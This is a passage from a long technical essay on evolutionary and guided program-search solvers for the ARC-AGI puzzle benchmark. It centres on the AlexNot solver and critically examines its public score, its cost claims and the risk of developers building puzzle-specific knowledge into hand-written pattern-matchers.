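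Montesanto's remedy was to leave out any colour that fills at least half the grid. In the invented task, "paint everything black" would then get no credit, because it gets none of the eight blue cells right. But "mirror" would get none either, because it puts the shape in the right place in red instead of blue.

Favole and colleagues compare objects as well as cells. They find the objects in the predicted and correct grids, pair those that overlap most, and compute five distances: in the number of objects (dₙ), the quality of the match (dₘ), colour (d꜀), shape (dₛ), and the position and size of the surrounding box (d_b). The combined distance is

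object distance = (dₙ + 2dₘ + d꜀ + dₛ + 0.5d_b) / 5.5, with a maximum of 1

total distance = object distance + 0.3 × cell distance

Under this score, "mirror" gets credit for a shape of the right form in the right place and loses some for the shape's colour and for the extra green object. A black grid has no objects to match. But the designers chose the weights, and they may help little with a rule that isn't about objects.

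### How the search gets stuck

"Paint everything black" is a local optimum, a program that no small change improves. Adding "mirror" or "recolour red as blue" to it leaves the grid black, and removing its only step brings the error back to 20. To reach the correct program, the search has to go through "mirror", which has a worse score. A local optimum can be recognised by a best score that stays above zero for many generations while almost no new program improves on it.

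Restarting with a new population often helps, and FairlySymbolic divides its time among five such restarts. In a study of 55 runs with different settings, it solved 86 of the 400 training tasks in every run, 122 in only some runs because of luck or settings, and 192 in none. More restarts would probably solve few of the 192, but Favole and colleagues caution that they can't attribute those failures to the language without checking whether it can express the solutions.

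A population can also lose its diversity as the descendants of one good program replace the rest. Recombining two near-copies then gives another near-copy. Montesanto attributes this loss to selecting too strictly for high scores. When it happens, the number of different programs, or of different grids they produce, falls while the best score stays the same.

FairlySymbolic therefore avoids duplicates within a generation and adds random programs when progress stalls. It chooses parents by lexicase selection, which compares programs on one kind of error at a time, such as the colours in the second example, rather than on their total score. After each comparison, it drops the programs that do clearly worse than the best. It goes through the kinds of error in a new random order each time, so a program that handles colours perfectly and everything else badly can still become a parent.

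Bloat occurs when programs grow by adding steps that achieve nothing. A program that mirrors the grid twice before doing anything useful makes the same errors as one that doesn't, so a score based on errors alone doesn't favor the shorter program. Average length then rises while the error stays flat, and deleting the extra steps doesn't change the output on the examples. These steps slow the search and can also make the answer wrong, because a step that has no effect on the examples may have one on the test grid.

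A penalty on description length grows with every step and so counteracts bloat. FairlySymbolic also tries deleting the rules of its best program one at a time. Once it has a program that fits all the examples, it searches again with a limit one rule lower, and repeats this until it finds nothing shorter or runs out of time.

### AlexNot's search and the global workspace

AlexNot's search is also evolutionary. Case and Danger call its architecture "highly modular & parallelizable", meaning that different parts can run at the same time.

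AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 16 out of 120, and evolution alone doesn't account for that. FairlySymbolic solved three of the same 120 with 64 minutes per task, 128 times as long as AlexNot takes. It didn't seem to be short of time, because it also solved three with 14 minutes per task. The extra 50 minutes only raised the number of tasks whose examples its programs fitted from seven to ten. AlexNot's advantage more likely comes from its primitives, its scoring or its pattern-matchers.

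Case and Danger name Global Workspace Theory as an inspiration. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed this theory of consciousness in the 1980s. It holds that the mind consists of many specialised processes, such as those that recognise faces or words, which run in parallel without our awareness. They compete for a small shared workspace. Whatever enters it becomes available to all the other processes, and we are conscious of it. Baars drew partly on earlier AI programs in which separate modules read from and wrote to a common "blackboard".

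Case and Danger presumably have in mind a solver in which the pattern-matchers and the procedures that alter programs are the specialists, and the best candidates so far occupy the workspace, where any specialist can work on them. One specialist might detect that a candidate produces the right shapes in the wrong colours, and another might add the recolouring step. Such a design could work well on puzzles even if the theory is wrong about consciousness.

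### Letting the programs vote

A search may end with several programs that fit all the examples. Case and Danger discuss this under the heading "Only a fool plays with one hypothesis". Since each additional bit halves a program's probability, a solver can weight the programs by length and let them vote on the test grid.

Suppose a search finds three programs that fit, with lengths of 20, 21 and 22 bits. Their relative weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, for a total of 1.75. If the 20-bit program predicts grid A and the other two predict grid B, A has a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%, and B has a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The solver submits A and B as its two attempts.

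If another 21-bit program predicted B, B would have 1.25 of a total of 2.25, or 56%, and would overtake A, even though the shortest program predicts A. The vote also avoids wasting an attempt on a duplicate answer. If the 20-bit and 21-bit programs both predicted A, a solver that submitted the answers of its two best programs would submit A twice.

These probabilities are only approximate, because the search hasn't found every program that fits. They can also depend on where the search got stuck. A population that has lost its diversity may contain fifty slightly different versions of one program, and if each version gets a vote, their answer wins. It's easy to count exact duplicates only once, but harder to decide when two programs are variants of the same idea.

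FairlySymbolic gets its independent votes by turning the whole task on its side or reflecting it, searching again from the beginning, and undoing the change in the resulting answers. The most frequent answer that differs from the first choice becomes the second attempt. If at least two of these searches produce it and none produces the first choice, the two answers swap places.

With 64 minutes per task, FairlySymbolic solved 103 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks on its first attempt and 110 with two. On ARC-AGI-2 the second attempt added nothing. A vote can't help when no program in the population implements the correct rule. In task 2c608aff, for example, FairlySymbolic's program draws lines from isolated pixels to other objects and gets all four examples right. But the test grid contains extra pixels in line with those objects, a case the examples don't cover, and the program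 wrongly connects them too.

### Measuring whether a solver knows when it doesn't know

The votes can also indicate how far to trust an answer, if the percentages are reliable. Case and Danger examine this in an experiment headed "Does AlexNot know when it doesn't know?" The usual measure is calibration. A solver is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

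To measure this, researchers run the solver on many tasks with known answers, group its answers by stated probability, and compare that probability with the share of answers in each group that were right. Suppose a solver is 90% sure of its answers to 20 tasks and gets 14 right, or 70%. It is 10% sure of its answers to another 80 and gets eight right, or 10%. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average gap weighted by the number of tasks, called the expected calibration error, is 4 points.

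Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The solver in this example got 22 of 100 tasks right, so if it had stated 22% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would have been zero.

The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The solver with two levels of confidence scores 0.122, and the one that always states 22% scores 0.172. With only 120 tasks in a test set, both measures are rough. If ten answers each have a probability of 60%, getting four to eight of them right would not be surprising.

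Program search can also become overconfident, because the votes add up to 100% over only the programs it has found. If a solver found only one program, that program's answer would get 100% of the vote even if it were wrong. One safeguard is to compare the program with a plain list of the output cells, which represents having no rule. In the earlier mirror task, the list took 59.8 bits, so a 58-bit program would be favoured by only about 3.5 to 1.

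Program length seems to be a useful guide to confidence. Favole and colleagues report how many of the FairlySymbolic programs that fitted all the examples of an ARC-AGI-1 training task also solved the test. A program with no rules applies a single operation, such as a rotation, to the whole grid.

| Rules in the program | Programs that fitted | Share that solved the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% |
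| 1 | 296 | 95% |
| 2 | 103 | 77% |
| 3 | 80 | 64% |
| 4 or more | 62 | 47% |

A solver that treated every perfect fit as equally reliable would greatly overestimate the reliability of its longer programs. The table doesn't prove that length itself causes the failures, since harder tasks also need longer programs, but the cause hardly matters when deciding how much to trust an answer. However, the percentages come from training tasks and could be too optimistic for ARC-AGI-2.

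### Letting a language model write the candidates

Another kind of evolutionary search uses a language model to change the programs. Random mutation may need thousands of attempts to find a useful change, but a language model can use the examples to identify where a program goes wrong and propose a sensible correction. Each proposal takes far more compute than a random mutation, so the search can try far fewer of them.

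Jeremy Berman's first solver of this kind evolved Python programs and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his second, which uses plain English instead because Berman found that the rules of many ARC-AGI-2 tasks were unwieldy to express in Python. xAI's Grok-4 model first writes 30 sets of instructions for a task. Other copies of the model then follow each set on every example, and the set gets credit for the examples, or the share of cells, that come out right.

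If no set is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the five best, using that set's mistakes as feedback. If that fails too, it writes five new sets that combine the strengths of the five highest-scoring ones. A task therefore gets at most 40 candidate sets.

This solver scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, both records at the time. It cost $8.42 per task on ARC-AGI-1, or at least 21 cents per candidate. A model may also misread instructions written in English, so a correct rule can get a bad score, whereas a Python program gives the same output every time. Berman acknowledges this drawback indirectly when he praises Python functions as "deterministic and testable".

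SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also trains the language model on the results of its own searches. Favole and colleagues describe two alternating phases. In the first, the model writes and refines programs for a set of tasks. In the second, SOAR turns these attempts into new pairs of problems and solutions and trains the model on them. Even a failed attempt is useful, because a program that was meant to mirror a grid but rotates it is a correct solution to a puzzle about rotation. SOAR solved 52% of the ARC-AGI-1 public test tasks and won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

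Most searches treat each task separately, so a useful program found for one task isn't available for the next. Eric Pang's solver saves promising programs in a library and shows the language model the best one for the current task. Favole and colleagues report that it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

It is hard to tell how much of such a score comes from the search and how much from the model. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) offers the clearest comparison, because it reports results on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for three models with and without evolutionary search.

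| Model | Alone | With evolution | Cost per task with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The search helped every model, but the choice of model mattered more. Gemini 3.1 Pro without evolution did much better than either of the other models with it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from evolution itself, since the searches also gave the models more attempts. To find out, Imbue would have to let each model write as many independent programs as it wrote during the search.

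Imbue faced the same failures as the purely symbolic searches. To escape local optima, it sometimes prompts the model for a small correction and sometimes for a new interpretation of the examples. To preserve diversity, it accepts a new program only if at least one of its output grids differs from its parent's.

Some programs fit the examples too narrowly. In task 1ae2feb7, every example has a red dividing line, but the test grids have a yellow line and a green one, so a program that looks for red gets the examples right but fails the test. Imbue therefore has a language model judge whether each program would carry over to the test inputs. Getting the examples right makes up 90% of a program's score, this judgement 7% and simplicity 3%.

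Dyachenko's solver uses a language model only at the start, to write programs in a small language made for ARC puzzles. An ordinary evolutionary search then takes over, running 8,000 candidate programs per generation on a graphics card. Favole and colleagues report that, on 60 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model's own programs solved two and the search solved four more.

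## Guiding the search with pattern-matchers

A random mutation can pick any operation in the language, including many that a person would rule out after one look at the examples. For instance, if every output grid is half as wide as its input, recolouring alone can't be the answer. AlexNot's pattern-matchers provide such first impressions. Case and Danger justify them by claiming that intuition is pattern-matching.

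### Intuition as recognition

The claim goes back to Herbert Simon, a psychologist, economist and pioneer of AI, who wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". His best-known evidence comes from a 1973 chess experiment, in which he and William Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, so the master's advantage wasn't simply a better memory. Simon argued that masters know tens of thousands of common groupings of pieces, and that seeing one brings to mind the moves that usually go with it.

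The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar in the 1980s, when he interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made under pressure. Typically a commander recognised the situation as a familiar kind, thought of one course of action, imagined how it would go, and carried it out unless he foresaw a problem. Commanders seldom compared options. A program search with pattern-matchers works in much the same way, but it has a better check, because the computer can run a candidate program on the examples instead of imagining how it would turn out.

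*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) applies the idea to program search. A chess player calculates only a few of the possible moves, because intuition has already narrowed them down. People solving an ARC task likewise think of a couple of rules and check those. By contrast, Knoop estimated that Greenblatt's method of sampling programs from GPT-4o would need more than 100 million programs per task to beat ARC-AGI-1. AlexNot tries to provide the intuition with ordinary code, whereas Chollet wanted to use deep learning.

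In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that experts' intuition deserves trust only where situations follow stable patterns and people have had the chance to learn them from feedback. ARC's rules share components, so intuition may have patterns to learn there even though no two tasks share a rule.

### Core knowledge

Those ingredients come from core knowledge. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler argued in 2007 that people start life with a few separate systems for understanding the world, and that much of their later learning builds on them. One system deals with objects. Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path, and to affect another object only by touching it. Others deal with agents and their goals, with number, and with the geometry of places. Spelke and Kinzler thought there might also be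 one for social groups.

The benchmark assumes a similar list. *ARCLE* (2024), which presents a training environment for ARC solvers, gives it as objectness, goal-directedness, counting, and geometry and topology (including properties such as having a hole). Melanie Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the purpose is to compare people and machines without testing language or other acquired knowledge.

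The two lists don't match exactly. Infants have only an approximate sense of number. At six months, they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, and children learn to count exactly only some years later. The hole-counting puzzle therefore requires a learned skill, though one that nearly everyone has.

### From a cue to a program part

Suppose a task has inputs 6, 8 and 14 cells wide, and outputs of the same height that are 3, 4 and 7 cells wide. A pattern-matcher divides each output's width by its input's width and gets one half every time. It proposes operations that could halve the width, such as keeping the left half, keeping the right half, squeezing the grid, or laying one half over the other and marking the cells where both have a colour. The search starts with these operations instead of the whole language.

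A single example would be weaker evidence, because the rule might cut a 4-wide object out of an 8-wide grid. The same ratio across three different widths is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even one example, though, rules out any program made only of steps like mirroring left to right and recolouring, because they never change a grid's width.

Another matcher looks for movement. It finds the connected groups of same-coloured cells in both grids, pairs those with the same shape and colour, and compares their positions. If an object always ends up three cells further right, the matcher proposes "move right by 3". If the distance varies but the object always stops against a wall, it proposes "move right until something is in the way". The matcher also supplies the operation's parameters. A 10×10 grid allows 360 possible shifts of up to nine cells in each direction, and the matcher narrows these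 to one.

Similar tests are possible for each kind of core knowledge.

| Cue in every example | Operations it suggests | Core knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Output half as wide as the input | Keep, squeeze or overlay halves | Geometry |
| Same shape and colour, new position | Move by a fixed distance or until contact | Objects |
| Output is a bar as long as the number of objects | Count, draw a line | Number |
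| A new line winds around obstacles to a coloured cell | Draw the shortest path | Goals |

Case and Danger call AlexNot's tests "core knowledge prior" pattern-matchers, and give movement, counting and same-different as examples of core knowledge. AlexNot's matchers presumably check for roughly these kinds of cues.

Matchers find cues most easily when a rule has one step. If the rule moves an object, mirrors the grid and then changes the colours, no object keeps its colour and many change shape, so the movement test finds nothing. ARC-AGI-2 combines more steps per task than its predecessor, which makes simple matchers less useful on the tasks where the search most needs guidance. A solver can partly address this by applying the matchers again after each step. For example, after a candidate program mirrors the grid, the matcher can compare the result with the correct output, and the movement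 may then be clear from the remaining differences.

### What guidance gains and what it loses

If hints cut the candidates for each step from 100 to 10, the number of possible four-step programs falls from 100 million to 10,000. At the 100,000 checks a second assumed earlier, the search takes a tenth of a second instead of 17 minutes.

But if the hints leave out even one operation that the solution needs, the search can't find that solution however long it runs. Suppose the hints for each step include the right operation 90% of the time, and misses at different steps are independent. For tasks that need four steps, the hints would then include every necessary operation in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases.

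| Steps in the solution | All programs | Share testable in 30 seconds | Programs after hints | Chance the solution survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 81% |
| 4 | 100 million | 3% | 10,000 | 66% |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 0.0003% | 1 million | 53% |

The hints hurt the solver on two-step rules because they make it miss a fifth of the solutions, when it could have tested every such rule without them. They help greatly on longer rules, even though they are wrong more often there.

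A solver can avoid most of the loss by treating the hints as probabilities. It might choose one of the 10 suggested operations 90% of the time and one of the other 90 the rest of the time. If all four operations in the solution are among the suggestions, it needs about 15,000 random draws on average to find the solution, which is little worse than checking all 10,000 suggested programs. If the hints miss one operation, it needs about 1.2 million draws, or 12 seconds. If they miss two, it needs 100 million, the same as with no hints. This suits an evolutionary search, where the hints can make some mutations more frequent.

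### Learned guidance

A developer can train a neural network to recognise which operations a task needs instead of writing the tests by hand. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, does this and also builds its own library of operations. It repeats a cycle of three steps. First it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using the network to choose which programs to try. Then it finds pieces that many of its solutions share and adds them to the library as new operations. Finally it trains the network on its solutions and on tasks it creates by running random programs from the library.

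On ARC, for example, if many solutions find the objects, pick the largest and crop the grid to it, DreamCoder could combine those three steps into one operation. With 100 primitives, the search could then reach this result by choosing from 101 operations instead of a million three-step sequences. DreamCoder adds an operation only if it shortens the combined description of the library and the solutions, which applies the minimum description length principle to the language itself.

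In one test on lists of numbers, DreamCoder started without a sorting operation. It built an operation for filtering a list, used that to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally sorted whole lists. Ellis and colleagues calculated that the same sorting program would take 32 function calls in the original language, and that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. The method's weakness is that it learns from tasks it has already solved, so it can't get started without easy tasks that lead up to the hard ones.

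*NSA* (Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda, 2026) kept the library fixed and measured what guidance adds. It started with ARGA, the solver that divides grids into objects, and added 15 primitives, such as mirroring the grid and joining objects with a line, to the original 12. It then trained a small transformer (25.3 million weights) to predict, from a task's examples, up to three primitives used in the task's solution. The search considers only the most likely primitives for each step.

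ARC doesn't have enough tasks to train such a network, so Batorski and colleagues made 31,125 artificial tasks with known solutions by running random programs on real ARC input grids. Before solving a task, the full version of NSA also trains on 2,500 artificial tasks made from that task's own input grids. Each solver had 30 minutes and one prediction per task.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 training tasks solved (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
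|---|---|---|
| ARGA, 12 primitives | 50 | 9 |
| 27 primitives, no guidance | 6 | 22 |
| 27 primitives, guided | 48 | 63 |
| 27 primitives, guided, with extra training on each task | 78 | 75 |

The extra primitives alone cut the number of solved training tasks from 50 to 6. Batorski and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger search space, but that can't fully explain the results, because the same change more than doubled the number of solved evaluation tasks, to 22. Perhaps more of the evaluation tasks needed the new primitives. The effect of guidance is clearer. With the same 27 primitives and the same search, the network's hints raised the number of solved training tasks from 6 to 48 and solved evaluation tasks from 22 to 63.

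This doesn't show that a network gives better hints than hand-written tests would, since Batorski and colleagues didn't try any. A network can learn about a new primitive from random programs that use it, while hand-written matchers need a person to work out when the primitive is useful and write a test for that. But random programs make puzzles that no person would design, and a network trained on them may miss cues that a person would find obvious. A bad hint is also easier to find and fix in a readable test than in millions of weights.

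### Whose knowledge solves the puzzle?

Whoever writes the matchers may build more than core knowledge into them. Chollet discusses this problem in his 2019 paper and distinguishes two standards of generalisation. Under the looser standard, a situation is new if the system hasn't met it before. The stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, also requires that the developer hasn't met it.

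Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Evans had access to the puzzles, so he could work out a general way to solve them and write it as code. Chollet argues that in such cases the developers are solving the test, not the AI.

A matcher for moving objects is fair by this standard, because people bring the same knowledge to the puzzles and ARC expects solvers to have it. A matcher that looks for rectangles with holes and proposes using them as a colour key would effectively encode the answer to one puzzle. Most matchers fall between these two, and reading the code may not show whether one is fair. Even general tests can leak information if the developer chose them after seeing which cues occur in the evaluation tasks. The number of unseen tasks a matcher helps to solve is a better indication of whether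 it is fair.

Developers have little excuse for looking at the evaluation tasks, since every concept in them also occurs in the training set, as Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Neural solvers can get the same kind of help when their developers generate large numbers of artificial puzzles that resemble the real ones. When judging how efficiently AI learns from ARC's examples, Vakde excludes solvers that rely on either human-designed biases or large amounts of synthetic data.

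The developer of Verantyx, a symbolic solver from early 2026, built knowledge into it almost one puzzle at a time. The developer is an undergraduate in Japan who posts on Hacker News as kofdai. *I beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2 using a CPU-only symbolic engine* describes kofdai's routine of studying tasks that the solver had failed, looking for the geometric pattern and designing a new primitive for it. An AI agent, Claude Code, then wrote the code and checked that the solver could still solve the tasks it had solved before. Verantyx grew to 26,000 lines of Python and solved 227 of 1,000 tasks, or 22.7%.

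kofdai calls these tasks the public evaluation set, but 1,000 is the size of the training set. The score is therefore not comparable with AlexNot's 13.33%, or with Grok 4's result on hidden tasks.

A commenter called jaen objected that kofdai had used language models to beat ARC-AGI "without using LLMs". In jaen's view, this was much like saving puzzle solutions written by a model, and the human's contribution was unclear. kofdai replied that Verantyx calls no language model while it solves a task. It searches a fixed vocabulary of about 60 primitives, whereas a language model can write any Python program. kofdai also argued that the score had risen steadily, with no solved task ever lost, and that this showed real progress in program synthesis.

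The reply is correct about how Verantyx runs, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a fixed vocabulary can still contain answers to puzzles that its developers have seen. The steady rise in score doesn't show that the vocabulary is general either, since a score can't fall if the developer rejects every change that loses a task. kofdai reports that each new primitive solved one to three tasks and that about 778 tasks remained. At that rate, Verantyx would need about 260 to 778 more primitives to finish the set, and those primitives might solve few tasks in the next one. Only a test on hidden tasks would show how much of the vocabulary is general.

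Case and Danger also used Claude models for their code and research. AlexNot's score is open to doubt if they or Claude shaped the matchers around the 120 public tasks, but not merely because they used Claude.

The choice of benchmark can favour a symbolic solver too. In *Setting your own homework*, Lampinen (2026) criticises research that explains human thought as symbol manipulation because its experiments tend to use exactly the structures the theory predicts, such as lists of numbers transformed by short programs. Anything that does well on such tasks has to behave roughly like a short program, however it works internally. ARC's grids and rules are similar. Success on them shows that hand-written tests can partly replace intuition on this kind of puzzle, but it is weak evidence that human intuition consists of such tests.

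### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built systems based on what experts knew. This helped immediately and was satisfying, but progress levelled off. Simpler methods that could use ever more computing power then overtook these systems by a wide margin.

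Sutton argued that hand-built systems eventually lose, and that building in knowledge holds research back because it takes up researchers' time and complicates the system in ways that make it harder to scale up. He also thought that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover them for itself.

ARC's recent history gives him a good deal of support. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026, and that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Hand-written knowledge has produced nothing close to that. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 62.7% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model also wrote symbolic descriptions of the games, which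 pleased Marcus. This supports using symbols, but not writing them by hand, since the model came up with the descriptions itself.

Case and Danger called their conclusion "The Sweet Lesson of Actually Understanding Stuff", evidently in reply to Sutton. They argue for a larger role for symbolic methods in AI mainly because these methods cost less, need little data, and produce reasoning that people can read and check. These arguments don't contradict Sutton's account of which methods eventually score highest. They estimate that AlexNot is over 5,000 times cheaper than the best 2025 competition entries with similar scores. Knoop estimates that computing becomes 100 times cheaper each decade. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would take about 18 years to close the gap, though better algorithms could close it much sooner.

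Sutton's lesson also doesn't count against all of AlexNot. He named two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search, and AlexNot is built around search. The matchers don't scale, because someone has to write each one. If a program could write its own matchers, as DreamCoder writes its own library, most of Sutton's objection would no longer apply, and people could still read the result. Case and Danger list combining language models, DreamCoder and AlexNot as an idea for future work, under the heading "Coding Agent, Code Thyself".

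## Reading AlexNot's score and cost

AlexNot's score of 13.33% corresponds to 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger describe this as "on par with" the top three private scores of the 2025 competition, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. However, the 2025 entries ran on different tasks, and the two cost figures measure different things.

### Sixteen tasks out of 120

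AlexNot solved 16 of 120 tasks, and it would probably solve a few more or a few fewer on another 120 of the same difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 8% to 21%. This interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not in the evolutionary search, which can solve a task in one run and miss it in the next.

The fairest comparison is with solvers that ran on the same tasks.

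| Solver | Type | Score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FairlySymbolic | Symbolic | 2.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small neural network | 7.8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, trained for longer | Small neural network | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Large language model | 12.1% |
| AlexNot | Symbolic | 13.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Large language model | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Large language model | 88.1% |

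FairlySymbolic is the only other solver in the table without a neural network, and AlexNot's lead over it is much too large to be due to chance.

The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights and repeatedly improves its answer. Its developer, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the version that scored 10% had trained on 1,280 public tasks for 48 hours, using four high-end graphics cards. Without any training, AlexNot solved four more tasks than that version, but the difference could easily be luck.

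The language models' scores come from Imbue's tests. ARC Prize put the public tasks online in March 2025, so the models may have seen some of these tasks in training, which would inflate their scores.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches and includes ten systems with scores on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Their median score was 8.2% and their mean was 12.6%. AlexNot would have been slightly above average in February 2026, when the survey ends.

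### A public score beside three private ones

Chollet and colleagues report that the best three entries of 2025 scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on the private tasks. Fourth place scored 6.67%. The top three were all neural. NVARC, the winner, was a fine-tuned model with four billion weights, according to NVIDIA. The ARChitects, in second place, used a network that fills in a blank grid, erases the cells it predicted with the least confidence and fills them in again, for 102 rounds. MindsAI, in third place, retrained its network on each task's examples and chose answers by a vote among the network's predictions for altered copies of the task.

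With 13.33% on the private tasks, AlexNot would have come third by less than one task. It would have been three percentage points behind the ARChitects, which could be due to luck. The gap of nearly 11 points to NVARC probably isn't, since two equally good solvers would differ by that much in only about 3% of samples of this size. It is therefore fair to call AlexNot "on par" with second and third place, but not with first.

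All this assumes that AlexNot would do as well on private tasks as on public ones. But a developer can inflate a public score without ever looking at the tasks, by keeping whichever version of a program does best on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a solver, each of which would solve 10% of tasks in the long run. On 120 tasks, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. If the versions' results were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 15% on average, five points above its long-run rate. Versions of one program mostly solve the same tasks, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

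Past solvers give some idea of how large the gap between public and semi-private scores might be. Only 11 of the 82 approaches that Vahdati and colleagues surveyed have both scores. On ARC-AGI-1, the semi-private score was lower by 10.8 points on average, and in one case by 37.8. On ARC-AGI-2, the average gap was only 2 points, though few systems have run on both sets.

The smaller figure is more relevant to AlexNot, because ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the three ARC-AGI-2 sets. The hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were harder than the public ones, so part of the larger gap came from difficulty rather than tuning. If AlexNot lost 2 points, it would score about 11%. If it lost the same share of its score as two earlier symbolic solvers did on ARC-AGI-1, it would score about 9% (Icecuber's rate) or 6% (MADIL's).

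AlexNot has run on hidden tasks in a joint entry with NVARC. The entry scored 31.53%, but that figure combines the two solvers' results.

A score of 24.03% would be 28.8 tasks out of 120, so the competition must give partial credit, presumably for getting one of a task's several test grids right. AlexNot's score equals exactly 16 tasks, but if Case and Danger scored it the same way, that total could include half credit for some tasks.

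### What 30 seconds of processor time cost

The arithmetic behind the cost claim is correct. ARC Prize lists the 2025 entries at $0.20 per task, and $0.20 divided by AlexNot's $0.000035 is about 5,700.

But the $0.20 is an allowance. Vahdati and colleagues explain that Kaggle, the website hosting the competition, limits each entry to about $50 of computing. Spread over the 240 hidden tasks, this is $0.21 per task, whether an entry uses all its time or only a tenth of it.

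AlexNot's figure, by contrast, depends on the price of processor time. At $0.000035 for 30 seconds, an hour on one processor core costs $0.0042. Large cloud companies typically charge about ten times as much. The figure would make more sense as the cost of electricity alone. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, $0.0042 buys 28 watts for an hour, which is plausible for one busy core and its share of the rest of the computer. Case and Danger may have counted only electricity, or they may have found an unusually cheap server.

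A third way to estimate AlexNot's cost is by its share of the competition machine's time. Case and Danger report that it processes all 240 hidden tasks on Kaggle's hardware in under five minutes. If $50 pays for a 12-hour run, five minutes cost about 35 cents, or $0.0014 per task. This overstates AlexNot's cost, since most of the money pays for graphics cards that it doesn't use.

| Price of AlexNot's computing | Cost per task | Times cheaper than $0.20 |
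|---|---|---|
| Case and Danger's figure | $0.000035 | 5,700 |
| A cloud processor core at 4 cents an hour | $0.00033 | 600 |
| Five minutes of a $50, 12-hour run | $0.0014 | 140 |

AlexNot is much cheaper than the 2025 entries by any of these measures, but it could be hundreds of times cheaper rather than thousands.

AlexNot's cost advantage also depends on which system it is compared with. The 2025 teams had good reason to use their whole allowance, because the competition ranked them by score alone. Vakde's small transformer, which was designed to be cheap, cost 67 cents to train and run on the 400 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. That is about 0.17 cents per task, or 48 times Case and Danger's figure for AlexNot. However, the transformer scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

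These figures exclude the work done beforehand. The neural entries require generating training puzzles and training the network before the competition starts, while AlexNot required two people and their AI assistants to write primitives and pattern-matchers.

The speed claim also depends on the hardware. A processor-second is one second of work by one core, so 240 tasks at 30 processor-seconds each take two hours on a single core. To finish in five minutes, AlexNot needs at least 24 cores. This is realistic on a server, since each core can work on a different task without waiting for the others. A laptop with eight cores would take 15 minutes.

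### What more spending might buy

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task because the foundation regards efficiency as part of intelligence. A solver that costs almost nothing is easy to place on this chart, but it is less clear how to weigh its low cost against a low score.

The survey divides score by cost. NVARC gets 120 percentage points per dollar, and the most accurate combination of language models gets only 2. By the same measure, AlexNot gets about 380,000. But a program that solved a single easy task almost for free could score even higher on this ratio, so it is little help in choosing a solver.

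AlexNot's low cost would be worth more if extra computing let it solve more tasks. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that, across systems with known costs on ARC-AGI-1, each tenfold increase in spending is associated with a score about 15 percentage points higher. If AlexNot followed this trend, spending as much as a 2025 entry would raise its score by 56 points, to about 70%.

That is very unlikely. The line compares different systems, and the expensive ones generally have better models. A single program search tends to level off because it runs out of solutions that its language can express or its mutations can reach. FairlySymbolic solved no more ARC-AGI-2 tasks with 50 extra minutes per task. To find out whether AlexNot also levels off, one would have to run it with limits of 30 seconds, five minutes and an hour, and compare how many tasks it solves.

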